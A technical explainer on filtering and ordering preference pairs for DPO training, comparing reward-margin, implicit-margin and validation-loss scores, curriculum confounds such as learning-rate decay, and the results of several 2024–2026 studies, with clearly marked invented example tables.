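# Selecting and scheduling preference data: filters by reward margin and difficulty, and whether they combine with training order

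## What selecting and scheduling preference pairs mean

Preference optimisation is a late stage of language model training, when the model can already write fluent text and follow instructions. Developers train the model on preference pairs. Each pair consists of a prompt and two responses, with the better one labelled "chosen" and the other "rejected". The default recipe goes through every pair in the dataset once, in random order.

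Researchers have tried to improve both parts of that recipe. Selection, or filtering, means choosing which pairs to keep before training, on the view that some pairs teach the model little or harm it. Scheduling means choosing when the model trains on each pair. The most common schedule is a curriculum, which goes from easy pairs to hard ones. Studies report gains from each method, but it isn't obvious whether the gains add up when the two are combined. The same score is often used both to select pairs and to order them, and training on the hard pairs last can be similar to leaving them out.

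### The DPO loss and the weight of each pair

Most work on these questions uses direct preference optimisation (DPO). *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced it as a simpler alternative to an older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback. In that method, developers first fit a reward model, a network that scores responses, to human comparisons. They then use reinforcement learning to raise the reward of the language model's responses, with a penalty of strength β for drifting from a frozen reference model. The reference model is usually the product of supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to reproduce given responses.

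For any reward function r, the model that best trades reward against drift has a closed form:

$$\pi_r(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

Here x is the prompt, y a response, and Z(x) a normalising constant that depends on the prompt alone. Rafailov and colleagues solved this equation for the reward:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log\frac{\pi_r(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

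The first term on the right is the implicit reward. It is positive for a response that the trained model makes more probable than the reference model does. Rafailov and colleagues then put this reward into the Bradley–Terry model, a standard statistical model of comparisons, in which the chosen response y_w beats the rejected response y_l with probability σ(r_w − r_l), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). The term with Z(x) is the same for both responses and cancels, which leaves the implicit margin m and a simple loss:

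$$m = \beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)} - \beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}, \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\log \sigma(m)$$

The DPO loss has no separate reward model. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that DPO still fits a reward model, which is the language model itself, and that people often misunderstand this.

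The derivative of −log σ(m) with respect to m is −σ(−m), so the gradient of the loss on one pair is

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L} = -\beta\,\sigma(-m)\,\left(\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w\mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\right)$$

The bracket gives the direction of the update, which raises the probability of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one. The factor σ(−m) is the pair's weight, between 0 and 1. The weight is 0.5 at m = 0. It falls to about 0.12 at m = 2, where the model already ranks the pair as labelled, and rises to about 0.88 at m = −2, where the model ranks the pair the wrong way. The wrongly ranked pair therefore gets about seven times the weight of the correctly ranked one. Rafailov and colleagues found the weight necessary in practice because, without it, the loss could make the language model degenerate.

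DPO thus already does soft selection during training, giving less weight to pairs the model has learned. But it can't distinguish a hard pair from a mislabelled one, because both have negative margins and so get large weights. This is much of the reason to filter pairs by hand.

The scale of m depends on β. *Principled Data Selection for Alignment* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses β = 0.01, so a margin of 2 requires the two log-probability ratios to differ by 200. At β = 0.1, they need to differ by only 20. Changing β does not reorder the pairs under a given model, but the numerical values of margins from studies with different β are not comparable.

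At the start of training, the margins carry no information, because DPO normally starts the trained model as an exact copy of the reference model. Both ratios are then 1, so both logarithms are 0, and every pair has m = 0, a loss of log 2 ≈ 0.69 and a weight of one half. In the linearised analysis of DPO in *Smaller Models, Better Rejects* (Cai, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), the pairs also differ at first only in the direction and size of their gradients, and each pair's weight decays as its margin grows.

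An implicit margin can therefore rank pairs before training only if it comes from another model that has already had preference training. Some other scores from language models avoid this restriction. Cai and colleagues ranked rejected responses by their plain likelihood under the reference model, which needs no further training. SimPO, a variant of DPO, defines its implicit reward from length-normalised likelihood, without a reference model.

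### Margins, ratings and validation loss

Several scores recur in the literature. An explicit margin is the chosen response's score minus the rejected one's, where both scores come from an outside source, usually a reward model. A rating difference is an explicit margin whose scores come from a human or a language model that grades responses on a fixed scale. These ratings are coarse, so many pairs tie. The implicit margin is m computed with an already trained model.

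To obtain that model with little compute, Deng, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *Less is More*, trained a small language model with DPO on a random seed set and compared its log-probabilities before and after training. They left out the factor β, which does not affect the ranking.

Validation loss, the remaining score, is the DPO loss on a pair under a scoring model that did not train on that pair. Gao and colleagues split the dataset in half, trained a scoring model on each half, and used each model to score the other half. They repeated this with three random splits in total and averaged the three losses for each pair. They call the six scoring models "reference models", a term also used for the frozen model in the DPO loss. The pairs are held out because a model can raise the margin of almost any pair it trains on, so a low loss on a training pair would show only that the model had trained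 on it.

Studies use such scores as a proxy for difficulty, meaning how hard a pair is to learn. Gao and colleagues also defined difficulty more directly by the learned step, the earliest training step after which a held-out pair's margin stays above a threshold of 0.4. Finding this step requires evaluating the model after every update, so they used validation loss as a proxy. The two measures, averaged over runs, agreed closely, with rank correlations above 0.92 in each of four models.

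Huang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Larger or Smaller Reward Margins to Select Preferences for Alignment?*, define both the explicit and the implicit margin as absolute values, whereas Deng and colleagues keep the sign. The choice matters most for pairs on which the model's ranking contradicts the label. In one example from the paper, the chosen response scored 6.2 higher than the rejected one under the reward model but 5.5 lower under the language model's implicit reward. The rejected response was the correct answer. A rule that selects pairs with small implicit margins would rank this pair near the top if the margins are signed and near the bottom if they are absolute.

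The six invented pairs in the table show how much the measures can differ. The implicit margins come from one imagined model, and the validation losses come from another that had not trained on these pairs.

| Pair | Rating difference | Explicit margin (reward model) | Implicit margin | Validation loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 3.0 | 2.4 | 0.13 |
| B | 3 | 5.0 | −1.8 | 1.70 |
| C | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.60 |
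| D | 2 | 1.5 | 0.3 | 0.31 |
| E | 1 | −0.6 | 1.2 | 0.47 |
| F | 5 | 0.9 | −0.4 | 0.97 |

Suppose a developer wants to keep half of them.

| Rule | Pairs kept, best first |
|---|---|
| Largest rating difference | F, A, B |
| Largest explicit margin | B, A, D |
| Smallest implicit margin, with sign | B, F, C |
| Smallest implicit margin, absolute value | C, D, F |
| Lowest validation loss | A, D, E |

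No two rules keep the same three pairs, and no pair passes all five. Pair B ranks first under two of the rules but has the worst validation loss of the six. The signed implicit margin rule keeps three pairs and the validation loss rule keeps the other three, because the loss −log σ(m) falls as m rises. Under the same scoring model, ranking by lowest loss is therefore the same as ranking by largest signed margin. Advice to keep pairs with small implicit margins is close to the opposite of advice to keep pairs with low validation loss, although both appear in the literature as ways of finding good data.

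Real data show the same kind of disagreement. On UltraFeedback, a widely used preference dataset, Deng and colleagues found only a weak correlation between explicit and implicit margins. Pairs with high implicit margins had explicit margins across the whole range, including strongly negative ones. Implicit margins from two models, with one and three billion parameters, correlated strongly with each other. The disagreement therefore seems to come more from the difference between the two kinds of score than from random noise in the models that produce them.

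### Selection, scheduling and the methods in between

Selection keeps only the preference pairs that score above or below a cut-off, which leaves a smaller dataset. Selective DPO, which Gao and colleagues built on validation loss, is an example. Scheduling uses the same kind of score to order the pairs. In pure scheduling, every pair still appears exactly once, so the model trains on the same data as in a shuffled run but in a different order.

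Many schedules change both the order of the pairs and how often each pair is seen. Some start with a small pool of easy pairs and widen it, so the easy pairs are repeated more often. *When Do Curricula Work?* (Wu, Dyer and Neyshabur, 2020) tested the effects of difficulty order and a growing pool separately, in experiments on earlier neural networks. Besides easy-to-hard and hard-to-easy orders, it included a "random curriculum", in which the pool grew on the same timetable but examples entered it in random order. If the random curriculum does as well as the easy-to-hard one, the gain comes from the growing pool and not from the difficulty order. Across thousands of orderings, the easy-to-hard order could help when training time was short or the data noisy, but the hard-to-easy order did not.

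Adaptive batch selection combines selection and scheduling. The trainer draws a batch of n pairs, scores them using the current model, and updates on the best K. *Adaptive Batch-Wise Sample Scheduling for Direct Preference Optimization* (Huang, Ban and colleagues, 2025) calls its version, SamS, a scheduling method and contrasts it with selection before training. Timing does affect which pairs are used, since a pair rejected at step 100 might have been selected at step 1,000. But in a single pass over the data, rejected pairs never return, so the model trains on only a subset, as it would after a filter.

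Whether it is worth updating difficulty scores during training depends on how stable difficulty is. Gao and colleagues tracked 300 test pairs across 40 combinations of model and training subset and found that the models learned them in a consistent order, which suggests that a single score computed in advance is enough. Huang, Ban and colleagues followed 16 pairs over 30,000 training steps and found that their relative losses shifted as the model changed. Both findings can be true, because the order in which pairs first become learnable may be stable even if the ranking of their losses changes during training.

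### Datasets and benchmarks

UltraFeedback contains prompts from many sources, each with model responses scored for quality. For DPO, researchers use versions cut down to one chosen and one rejected response per prompt. Other versions keep the prompts but replace the responses. In one version described by Deng and colleagues, an instruction-tuned model generates five responses to each prompt, a reward model scores them, and the highest- and lowest-scoring responses become the pair.

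Most of the reported results come from three benchmarks, each usually judged by a strong language model. AlpacaEval 2 measures how often the judge prefers the tested model's response to GPT-4 Turbo's across 805 prompts. Because judges tend to favor long answers, it reports both a raw win rate and a length-controlled (LC) win rate that corrects for this bias. Arena-Hard gives a win rate against an earlier GPT-4 model. MT-Bench grades responses from 1 to 10 but separates methods poorly. Gao and colleagues compared 14 ways to run preference training on one Mistral model with seven billion parameters, and the MT-Bench scores under a GPT-4 judge all lay between 6.7 and 7.4, while the LC win rates ranged from 9.8% to 27.1%. Some studies save money by using a reward model as the judge on the AlpacaEval prompts, which is convenient for tracking many checkpoints, but its score is not the same quantity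 as the official win rate.

### Four runs that test the combination

Testing whether selection and scheduling combine takes four runs: all pairs shuffled, all pairs sorted from easy to hard, a selected subset shuffled, and the same subset sorted. The scores in this table are invented LC win rates, in per cent.

| | Shuffled | Sorted easy to hard |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 15.0 | 17.0 |
| Selected subset | 20.0 | 20.5 |

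Selection alone gains 20.0 − 15.0 = 5.0 points. Sorting alone gains 17.0 − 15.0 = 2.0 points. If the gains simply added up, the sorted subset would score 15.0 + 5.0 + 2.0 = 22.0. It scores 20.5, so the combined effect is 20.5 − 22.0 = −1.5 points. In general,

combined effect = (subset sorted) − (subset shuffled) − (all sorted) + (all shuffled).

A value of zero means that the gains add up. A negative value means that they overlap, as they do here, where sorting adds 2.0 points on the full dataset but only 0.5 on the filtered subset. We would expect this if sorting helped mainly by limiting the effect of hard pairs, which the filter also does. If the sorted subset had reached 24.0, the combined effect would have been +2.0, and each technique would have helped more when used with the other. This could happen if, for example, mislabelled pairs were concentrated among the hardest pairs in the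 full dataset and spoiled a curriculum that works well on clean data.

All four numbers are necessary. The first and last alone show that selection and scheduling together gained 5.5 points, but not how much each contributed. The first three runs allow a comparison of the separate gains, but don't show the effect of combining the two methods.

The combined effect is also harder to measure than either separate gain. If each of the 805 AlpacaEval prompts counts as a win or a loss, a win rate of 20% has a standard error of about 1.4 points. The combined effect is calculated from four such scores, so if their errors were independent, its standard error would be twice as large, about 2.8 points. The four runs share their prompts, which should lower that figure, but differences between random seeds raise it. An effect of −1.5 points from single runs would therefore not be good evidence that the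 true effect differs from zero.

### Three confounds

Stopping an easy-to-hard run halfway also selects data. The halfway checkpoint has seen only the easiest half of the pairs, so apart from its learning rate, it is the same as a run trained on just that half in the same order. Anyone who reports the best checkpoint of a sorted run instead of the last may be crediting the curriculum with the effect of a filter.

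*Beyond Random Sampling* (2025) tested the effects of filtering and order separately in pretraining. It took three curriculum runs that had peaked early and then declined, shuffled the data each had seen before its best checkpoint, and trained again on that data. Training on the shuffled subsets beat training on the full dataset in random order, which is a gain from filtering. The original ordered runs did better still, which points to a further gain from order. That second comparison somewhat favours the ordered runs, because their checkpoints were chosen for having scored highest.

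A stricter control keeps the mix of easy and hard examples fixed and varies only their order. *Curriculum Learning as Transport* (2026) compared an easy-to-hard schedule with its reverse and with an unordered baseline matched for exposure, in supervised fine-tuning experiments with three models and three data budgets. The easy-to-hard schedule did not have the best average on the hardest questions in any of the nine settings.

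The learning rate, which sets the size of each update, usually falls over the course of a run, so later pairs get smaller steps. With linear decay from a peak to zero, the learning rate averages 95% of the peak in the first tenth of the run and 5% in the last tenth. If the pairs are sorted from easy to hard, the hardest tenth therefore gets about one nineteenth of the step size of the easiest tenth, and the harder half gets a quarter of the total step size. DPO's weighting cannot make up for this, because σ(−m) starts at 0.5 and never exceeds 1, so it can at most double a pair's weight. Sorting under a decaying learning rate therefore acts as a weak filter against hard pairs, even when the run goes to the end.

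Direct evidence that this matters comes from pretraining. In *How Learning Rate Decay Wastes Your Best Data in Curriculum-Based LLM Pretraining*, Luo, Sun and colleagues (2025) trained models with 1.5 billion parameters on data sorted from lowest to highest quality. The sorted order clearly beat random order at a constant learning rate, but most of the benefit disappeared under standard decay. They improved the mean benchmark score by 1.64% over random order by using a gentler decay and averaging the last few checkpoints.

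*Data Schedules and Learning Rate Schedules Should Be Designed Together* (2026) reports that the better of two data orders in mid-training depended on the learning rate schedule. In mid-training, a pretrained model moves on to a smaller, more valuable dataset, here mostly mathematics. With computation and the amount of mathematical text held fixed, and the learning rate falling throughout, mixing the mathematics with web text over a longer stretch gave a lower final loss on mathematics than saving it all for the end. At a constant learning rate, saving it for the end gave the lower loss. In all 19 sweeps, the best results came from holding the learning rate at its peak after the mathematics had begun and lowering it only over the last 10 to 40% of the stretch containing mathematics.

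These numbers can't be assumed to hold for DPO, which uses far less data and a different loss. But a DPO study that tests a curriculum under only one learning rate decay schedule can't rule out that another schedule would reverse its result. Repeating the four runs at a constant learning rate would show how much of the result depends on the decay.

The remaining confound is the number of updates. With batches of 128, one pass over 60,000 pairs gives about 469 updates, and one pass over a filtered subset half that size gives about 234. The model trained on the subset stays closer to the reference model, and its learning rate falls over fewer steps. Either difference could change the score, regardless of which pairs the filter kept. A second pass over the subset restores the number of updates, but the model then sees each pair twice, which is another difference between the runs.

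A selected subset is usually compared with a random subset of equal size. Huang, Wu and colleagues, for example, compared the top 40% of pairs under several scores with 40% drawn uniformly from the same dataset. In the invented example, suppose a shuffled random subset of the same size scores 16.5. Then 1.5 of the 5.0 points credited to selection come from training on less data, and the other 3.5 come from the choice of pairs.

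## Keeping the pairs with the smallest implicit margin

Deng and colleagues developed a filter called BeeS, which combines explicit and implicit margins and keeps the pairs where they are large. Qi, Xu and Jin (2025) propose roughly the opposite in *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap*. They keep the tenth of the dataset with the smallest implicit reward margins under a DPO-trained model. They regard these pairs as the hardest and argue that a model learns the most from them. In their experiments, training on this tenth usually produced a better model than training on a random tenth, and sometimes a better one than training on the whole dataset.

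### The score and its sign

Qi and colleagues score each pair by its implicit margin m, which they compute with two ready-made models. The trained model, called the selector, has already had preference training, and the reference model is the same model before that training.

They keep the pairs whose score falls below a cut-off, which they set either directly or by choosing what share of the data to keep. By default, the selector is LLaMA3-iterative-DPO-final, a model with eight billion parameters, and the reference is its SFT checkpoint. They then train a different model on the chosen pairs. Scoring takes four forward passes per pair, one for each model on each response, and requires no training if a suitable selector already exists.

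The default score sums log-ratios over all the tokens of a response without normalising for length, so a long response can accumulate a larger reward than a short one. Qi and colleagues also tested dividing each response's reward by its number of tokens before subtracting, but this worked less well.

A footnote in the paper specifies that the margin is signed, so the pairs that rank first are those on which the selector most strongly favours the response labelled as worse, rather than those with a margin near zero.

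Because of this detail, if the selector's ranking contradicts more than 10% of the labels, the lowest tenth of the dataset, which the method selects, consists entirely of pairs with negative margins. Qi and colleagues don't report the share of negative margins in their data, but it probably exceeds 10%. In *RLTHF* (2025), a reward model trained on the full set of human labels still contradicted 25% of them in one dataset and 20% in another. Implicit rewards are often less accurate than dedicated reward models. In *RMGAP* (2026), a benchmark of how well reward models generalise across different preferences, the implicit reward of Tulu-3-8B-DPO scored about 55, while the best dedicated reward model of similar size scored about 70. Qi and colleagues used that Tulu model as an alternative selector.

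### Does a small margin mean a useful update?

The main theoretical argument for keeping pairs with small margins concerns gradient size. The size of a pair's gradient is proportional to the DPO weight σ(−m), where m is now the margin under the model being trained, and to the size of the difference between the two responses' log-probability gradients. The weight is 0.05 at m = 3 and 0.5 at m = 0, so a pair the model has not yet separated gets about ten times the weight of one it has separated well. Qi and colleagues also argue from information theory. The model predicts that the chosen response wins with probability σ(m), and the entropy, or uncertainty, of this prediction is highest at m = 0.

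Both arguments assume that margins are positive or zero. Qi and colleagues state that the weight reaches its maximum of one half at m = 0, but two equations later they correctly note that it approaches 1 as the margin becomes very negative. They treat negative margins as undesirable and analyse only well-aligned data, where m ≥ 0. The selection procedure has no such restriction and takes the most negative margins first. At m = −3 the weight is 0.95, so the gradient argument still supports selecting the pair. The entropy argument doesn't, because entropy is only about a quarter of its maximum there, the same as at m = 3. Selecting for uncertainty would require ranking pairs by the absolute value of the margin.

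The analysis also leaves out the size of the difference between the two log-probability gradients, which varies from pair to pair and is not necessarily large when the margin is small. In addition, the margins come from the selector, but DPO trains a different model, starting with the same weight on every pair. The selector's margins can predict later weights only if the same pairs are hard for both models.

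Even a correct prediction of a pair's gradient size would not show whether the pair is useful, because the direction of the update depends on the label. Suppose the selector gives a correctly labelled pair a margin of +3. If an annotator had swapped the two responses by mistake, the margin would be −3, the weight would rise from 0.05 to 0.95, and the update would push the model towards the worse response. Ranking by signed margin would move the pair from near the bottom of the list to near the top.

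Keeping the pairs with the smallest implicit margin can concentrate labelling errors. In an invented example, 10,000 of 100,000 pairs have swapped labels, and the selector identifies the better response 80% of the time, whether or not the label is right. It ranks the responses in the opposite order to the label for 18,000 correctly labelled pairs and 8,000 swapped ones. The lowest tenth by margin comes from these 26,000 pairs, of which 31% are mislabelled, compared with 10% of the whole dataset. The other 69% are correctly labelled pairs that the selector got wrong, and they may be very good training data.

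Evidence from reward model training supports the worry that low-scoring pairs may be mislabelled. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024) reports that the 20% of pairs with the lowest preference strength significantly worsened a reward model's performance on test data, and that flipping their labels improved it. *RLTHF* reports a similar result for DPO, with larger gains from labels flipped to agree with the reward model than from the original labels. But these studies did not rank pairs by a DPO model's implicit margin, and Deng and colleagues found that implicit and explicit margins are only weakly related, so label quality among the lowest-ranked pairs may differ greatly between the two rankings.

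### Earlier work on choosing pairs to label

Researchers used implicit margins to choose which pairs to label before anyone applied them to labelled datasets. In *Active Preference Learning for Large Language Models*, Muldrew, Hayes and colleagues (2024) used the gradient argument to support the opposite rule, selecting the pairs with the largest absolute differences in implicit reward. They reasoned that if the model ranked such a pair wrongly, the correction would be large. They trained models of about 800 million parameters on labels from GPT-4 and averaged the results over nine random seeds. With 256 labelled pairs on a film review task, the win rate was 82%, against 76% for random selection. With 512 pairs on a summarisation task, it was 60% against 56%.

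Yang, Cui and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Preference Pairs Are Created Equal*, found that pairs with small margins worked best. They used a Llama model that had already had one round of DPO to generate eight responses to each of 20,000 prompts, selected pairs by absolute margin, and had a reward model label them. On AlpacaEval 2, training on the smallest-margin pairs gave better results than training on random pairs, and the largest-margin pairs gave the worst. The implicit reward agreed with the labels on only 54 to 55% of the pairs in the small-margin selections and 61 to 63% in the large-margin ones.

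Choosing pairs to label differs from filtering labelled pairs, because without a label neither response is known to be the chosen one and the margin has no sign. By "smallest", Yang and colleagues mean closest to zero, so their result does not support putting the most negative margins first. Qi and colleagues justify their method with a similar argument about uncertainty, but a signed ranking can select the pairs the model gets confidently wrong, which Muldrew and colleagues were looking for. Those pairs are valuable when a consistent judge has freshly labelled them, but in an old dataset with noisy labels, some of them are labelling mistakes.

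### Reward models and DPO on a tenth of the data

Qi and colleagues tested their method on four datasets. SHP contains 385,000 human preferences. Skywork (77,000 pairs), UltraFeedback (61,000) and RLHFlow (100,000) are synthetic, meaning an automated system produced the preferences. With data from each dataset, they trained a reward model from the two-billion-parameter Gemma-2-2b-it and measured how often it scored the better response higher on RewardBench, a collection of test pairs. They also ran DPO on the eight-billion-parameter Tulu3-SFT and measured win rates on AlpacaEval 2, with GPT-4o as the judge.

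They compared their subset with five baselines: the full dataset, a random 10%, and three filters that also kept 10%. The filters were ZIP, which favours text that is hard to compress; DiverseEvol, which picks examples as unlike each other as possible; and SDPO, their name for the Selective DPO method of Gao and colleagues.

The overall RewardBench accuracies, in per cent, were as follows.

| Dataset | Smallest margin, 10% | Random 10% | Best other filter, 10% | Full dataset |
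|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHP | 70.6 | 68.8 | 70.1 | 70.1 |
| Skywork | 75.9 | 71.9 | 73.6 | 78.1 |
| UltraFeedback | 73.3 | 70.2 | 72.9 | 73.9 |
| RLHFlow | 75.2 | 73.9 | 76.1 | 75.6 |

The small-margin subset beat the random one on all four datasets, by 2.5 points on average. Qi and colleagues write that their method surpasses full-data training in over 67.5% of cases, but in their results it is ahead in 11 of 20 (55%), counting the four RewardBench categories and the total for each dataset. Its total is higher only on SHP. The paper describes the totals as averages of the four categories, but the reported totals don't match those averages. With plain averages, the subset would beat full-data training on every dataset except Skywork.

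In the Chat-Hard category, which tests pairs that are difficult to tell apart, the small-margin subset beat the random one by about 12 points for SHP and 14 for Skywork. In Reasoning, it scored below the random subset for three of the four datasets and below the full dataset for all four. Most labels in the selected tenth must be informative, even if the share of errors is higher than in the rest of the data. Mostly wrong labels would have trained the reward model to score the worse response higher, and its accuracy would have been below 50%.

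For DPO, the LC win rates were:

| Dataset | Smallest margin, 10% | Random 10% | Best other filter, 10% | Full dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHP | 17.92 | 16.58 | 17.22 | 17.84 |
| Skywork | 20.56 | 19.60 | 18.74 | 18.13 |
| UltraFeedback | 18.41 | 17.53 | 17.83 | 18.44 |
| RLHFlow | 19.85 | 18.57 | 18.34 | 18.74 |

Tulu3-SFT scored 2.57% before DPO, so every version of the data produced most of the available improvement. The small-margin subset beat the random subset by 0.9 to 1.3 points and matched or beat the full dataset. Its raw win rates were also higher than those of both alternatives on all four datasets. With 805 prompts and one reported score per setting, a gain of about one point on any single dataset could be chance, so the consistency across four datasets is better evidence than the size of any one gain.

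The Skywork results show why the comparison needs a random subset. The small-margin subset beat the full dataset by 2.4 points, the largest such gain in the table. But a random tenth of the data also beat the full dataset, by 1.5 points, so only the remaining 1.0 point can be credited to the choice of pairs.

Qi and colleagues do not say in what order the models trained on the selected pairs. Their algorithm sorts the dataset only to find the cut-off, then returns a subset. The order was probably random, because they followed standard implementations for both tasks, and these normally shuffle the data. The study has no run with sorted pairs, on either the full dataset or the subset, so it tests selection alone and can't show whether a curriculum would add to the gain.

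### How much to keep, and other checks

Qi and colleagues recommend keeping 10 to 15% of the data. The evidence comes from reward models trained on SHP.

| Share of SHP kept | RewardBench total (%) |
|---|---|
| 5% | 62.8 |
| 10% | 70.6 |
| 15% | 71.1 |
| 20% | 70.8 |
| 30% | 69.8 |
| 50% | 69.9 |
| 100% | 70.1 |

The curve is nearly flat from 10% upwards, and 20% does slightly better than 10%. The recommended range may not carry over to other datasets or to DPO, which this test did not cover.

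The sharp drop at 5% is probably not due only to a shortage of data, because 5% of SHP is about 19,000 pairs, three times as many as the 6,100 UltraFeedback pairs that gave 73.3%. The lowest 5% contains the most negative margins, where mislabelled pairs should be most common, so wrong labels could explain the poor result. Training on a random 5% of SHP would have tested this explanation, but the study did not include such a run. It also did not include a run that skipped the most negative margins and kept the pairs near zero, which is the selection the theoretical argument supports.

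The remaining checks used reward models trained on 10% of Skywork. Their scores changed little with the model used to select the pairs: 75.9% with Llama, 75.0% with Tulu and 74.9% with a two-billion-parameter Gemma, all well above the 71.9% from a random subset. Qi and colleagues conclude that models largely agree on which pairs are hard, but similar final scores are only indirect evidence for that, since different subsets can train equally good models.

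Dividing the margin by length lowered the result from 75.9% to 74.2%. Yang and colleagues had also found that raw margins did at least as well as normalised ones. Because raw margins might favour long responses, Qi and colleagues also trained on the longest 10% of pairs, which gave 73.0%. Selecting by length alone therefore gives about 1.1 of the 4.0 points that the method gained over random selection. The pairs the method selected were only about 7% longer than the dataset average, so length explains little of its advantage.

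The comparison with SDPO is hard to interpret because two papers describe the method differently. Qi and colleagues say it selects pairs with a large policy margin and low reward model uncertainty, whereas Gao and colleagues describe a filter that removes overly difficult pairs, identified by validation loss. SDPO did no better than random selection on LC win rate in the DPO experiments, but it is unclear whether this was the method Gao and colleagues proposed. Large margins have also been reported to help on the same two tasks. *Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model* (Lin, Lu and colleagues, 2025) found that keeping pairs with large reward differences improved reward models, and that this also held for DPO. *Are Easier or Harder Examples Better?* (Wibisono, Ismail and colleagues) calls the findings on this question contradictory.

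## Why studies disagree about large and small margins

Qi and colleagues keep the pairs with the smallest margins, while Deng and colleagues use BeeS to keep those with the largest. Both report gains, and two other studies try to explain why. Huang, Wu and colleagues argue that explicit and implicit margins measure different things, and that a useful pair has a large explicit margin and a small implicit one. Wibisono and colleagues argue that earlier comparisons confused difficulty with other properties of the pairs. When they repeated the comparison with rewards they could treat as exact, pairs with large margins gave better results.

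### Alignment potential

Huang and colleagues start from DPO's reward equation. Subtracting the rejected response's equation from the chosen response's shows that each pair's implicit margin m equals its explicit margin e once the model has fully learned the reward function. Before then, the two differ, and the distance |e − m| measures how much the model still has to learn from the pair.

This distance is also large when m is far above e. DPO can't correct that, because its loss always pushes m upwards. Huang and colleagues therefore drop the absolute value and use e − m, which they call M₊. This score is high when the reward model strongly prefers the chosen response and the language model doesn't.

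M₊ is highest when the two models strongly disagree about which response is better, and sometimes the reward model is the one that is wrong. One example is the pair mentioned earlier, with an explicit margin of 6.2 and an implicit margin of −5.5. Its prompt asks what Zulu soldiers were called and tells the model to write "No answer" if the passage doesn't give the name. The passage doesn't, but the reward model scored an incorrect response higher than "No answer". The pair's M₊ is 6.2 − (−5.5) = 11.7, nearly seven times the dataset's average, so a filter based on M₊ would rank this mislabelled pair near the top.

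To prevent this, Huang and colleagues take the absolute value of each margin separately. They call the result alignment potential:

$$M_{AP} = |e| - |m|$$

The Zulu pair now scores 6.2 − 5.5 = 0.7, below the dataset's average of about 1.3.

The absolute values don't show which model is wrong. If the language model had confidently agreed with the label, with m = +5.5, the pair would also have scored 0.7. So would a correctly labelled pair that the language model confidently ranked the wrong way, although correcting that mistake might be very useful. Selecting by alignment potential loses some of these pairs in order to exclude mislabelled ones, and it doesn't exclude every mislabelled pair. For example, pair B in the invented table of six pairs, with an explicit margin of 5.0 and an implicit margin of −1.8, scores 3.2, the highest of the six.

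Huang and colleagues took the top tenth of a dataset under M₊ and under alignment potential, sampled 1,000 of the selected pairs, and asked GPT-4 which response was better. GPT-4 agreed with the reward model's labels more often on the pairs chosen by alignment potential, in both the Gemma and the Llama dataset. This suggests that confident contradictions do contain many labelling errors. But the check used the judging prompt from Arena-Hard, a benchmark later used to score the trained models, so it partly measures agreement with that benchmark's judging criteria.

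### The weight on the implicit margin

At the start of a first round of DPO, every implicit margin is zero, so alignment potential equals the size of the explicit margin. Taken literally, the derivation implies keeping the pairs with the largest explicit margins.

Huang and colleagues avoid this problem by using SimPO's implicit reward, which is β times the average log-probability per token and needs no reference model. It measures how likely each response's tokens are, on average, under the model before preference training. But it doesn't equal the explicit reward at DPO's optimum, so the derivation motivates the filter they tested but doesn't strictly imply it.

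The two margins also come in different units, and β sets the exchange rate. As β approaches zero, the implicit term vanishes and the filter ranks pairs by largest explicit margin. As β grows very large, the implicit term dominates and the filter ranks them by smallest implicit margin. In practice, Huang and colleagues divided each margin by its standard deviation across the dataset and multiplied the implicit one by a weight α:

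$$M_{AP} = \frac{|e|}{\sigma_e} - \alpha\,\frac{|\ell|}{\sigma_\ell}$$

Here ℓ is the difference between the two responses' average log-probabilities per token, and σ_e and σ_ℓ are the standard deviations of |e| and |ℓ|. The values considered for α range from 0.25 to 5. Without the rescaling, these weights give the following selections for the six invented pairs.

| Weight α | Pairs kept, best first |
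|---|---|
| 0.25 | B, A, D |
| 1 | B, D, A |
| 2.5 | D, B, C |
| 5 | D, C, F |

At α = 0.25 the rule keeps the pairs with the largest explicit margins, and at α = 5 it keeps those with the smallest absolute implicit margins. Huang and colleagues used α = 2.5 for two datasets and α = 1 for another in their filtering experiments, and they list the need to tune α as a limitation. Tuning also makes comparisons with the simple margins a little unfair, because α can be set to match either margin or anything in between, which gives the rule more chances to do well.

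### Filtering and self-play results

In their main filtering test, Huang and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-2-9B-it for one pass, mainly with SimPO. For each model, they took a dataset of responses to UltraFeedback prompts, labeled by the reward model ArmoRM, and kept the top 40%, or about 24,000 pairs. Compared with training on a random 40%, selecting by alignment potential produced the following gains in percentage points.

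| Model | LC win rate | Arena-Hard win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | +2.5 | +4.7 |
| Gemma-2-9B-it | +6.2 | +7.1 |

At win rates near 50%, the difference between two independent AlpacaEval scores has a standard error of about 2.5 points, so the Llama gain on that benchmark is weak evidence by itself. The Gemma gains are harder to attribute to chance. Alignment potential also ranked first when the Llama labels came from a different reward model and when Gemma was trained with DPO instead of SimPO.

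Huang and colleagues report that selecting pairs with large explicit margins and selecting pairs with small implicit margins each improved alignment, though combining the two improved it more. Favoring large margins and favoring small ones can therefore both be good advice for the same dataset, depending on which kind of margin is meant.

The paper also gives a theorem that favours training on the pairs with the largest gap. It assumes a simplified model with K possible responses to a prompt, a known true reward and an ideal step size. Let V be the variance, across responses, of the difference between the model's implicit reward and the true reward. V is zero when the model is optimal. Updating on a random pair lowers V by V/K on average, while updating on the pair with the largest |e − m| lowers it by at least 2V/K. Choosing the largest-gap pair therefore takes less than half as many steps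 as random sampling. In a simulation with ten responses, random sampling took about six times as many steps as choosing the largest-gap pair.

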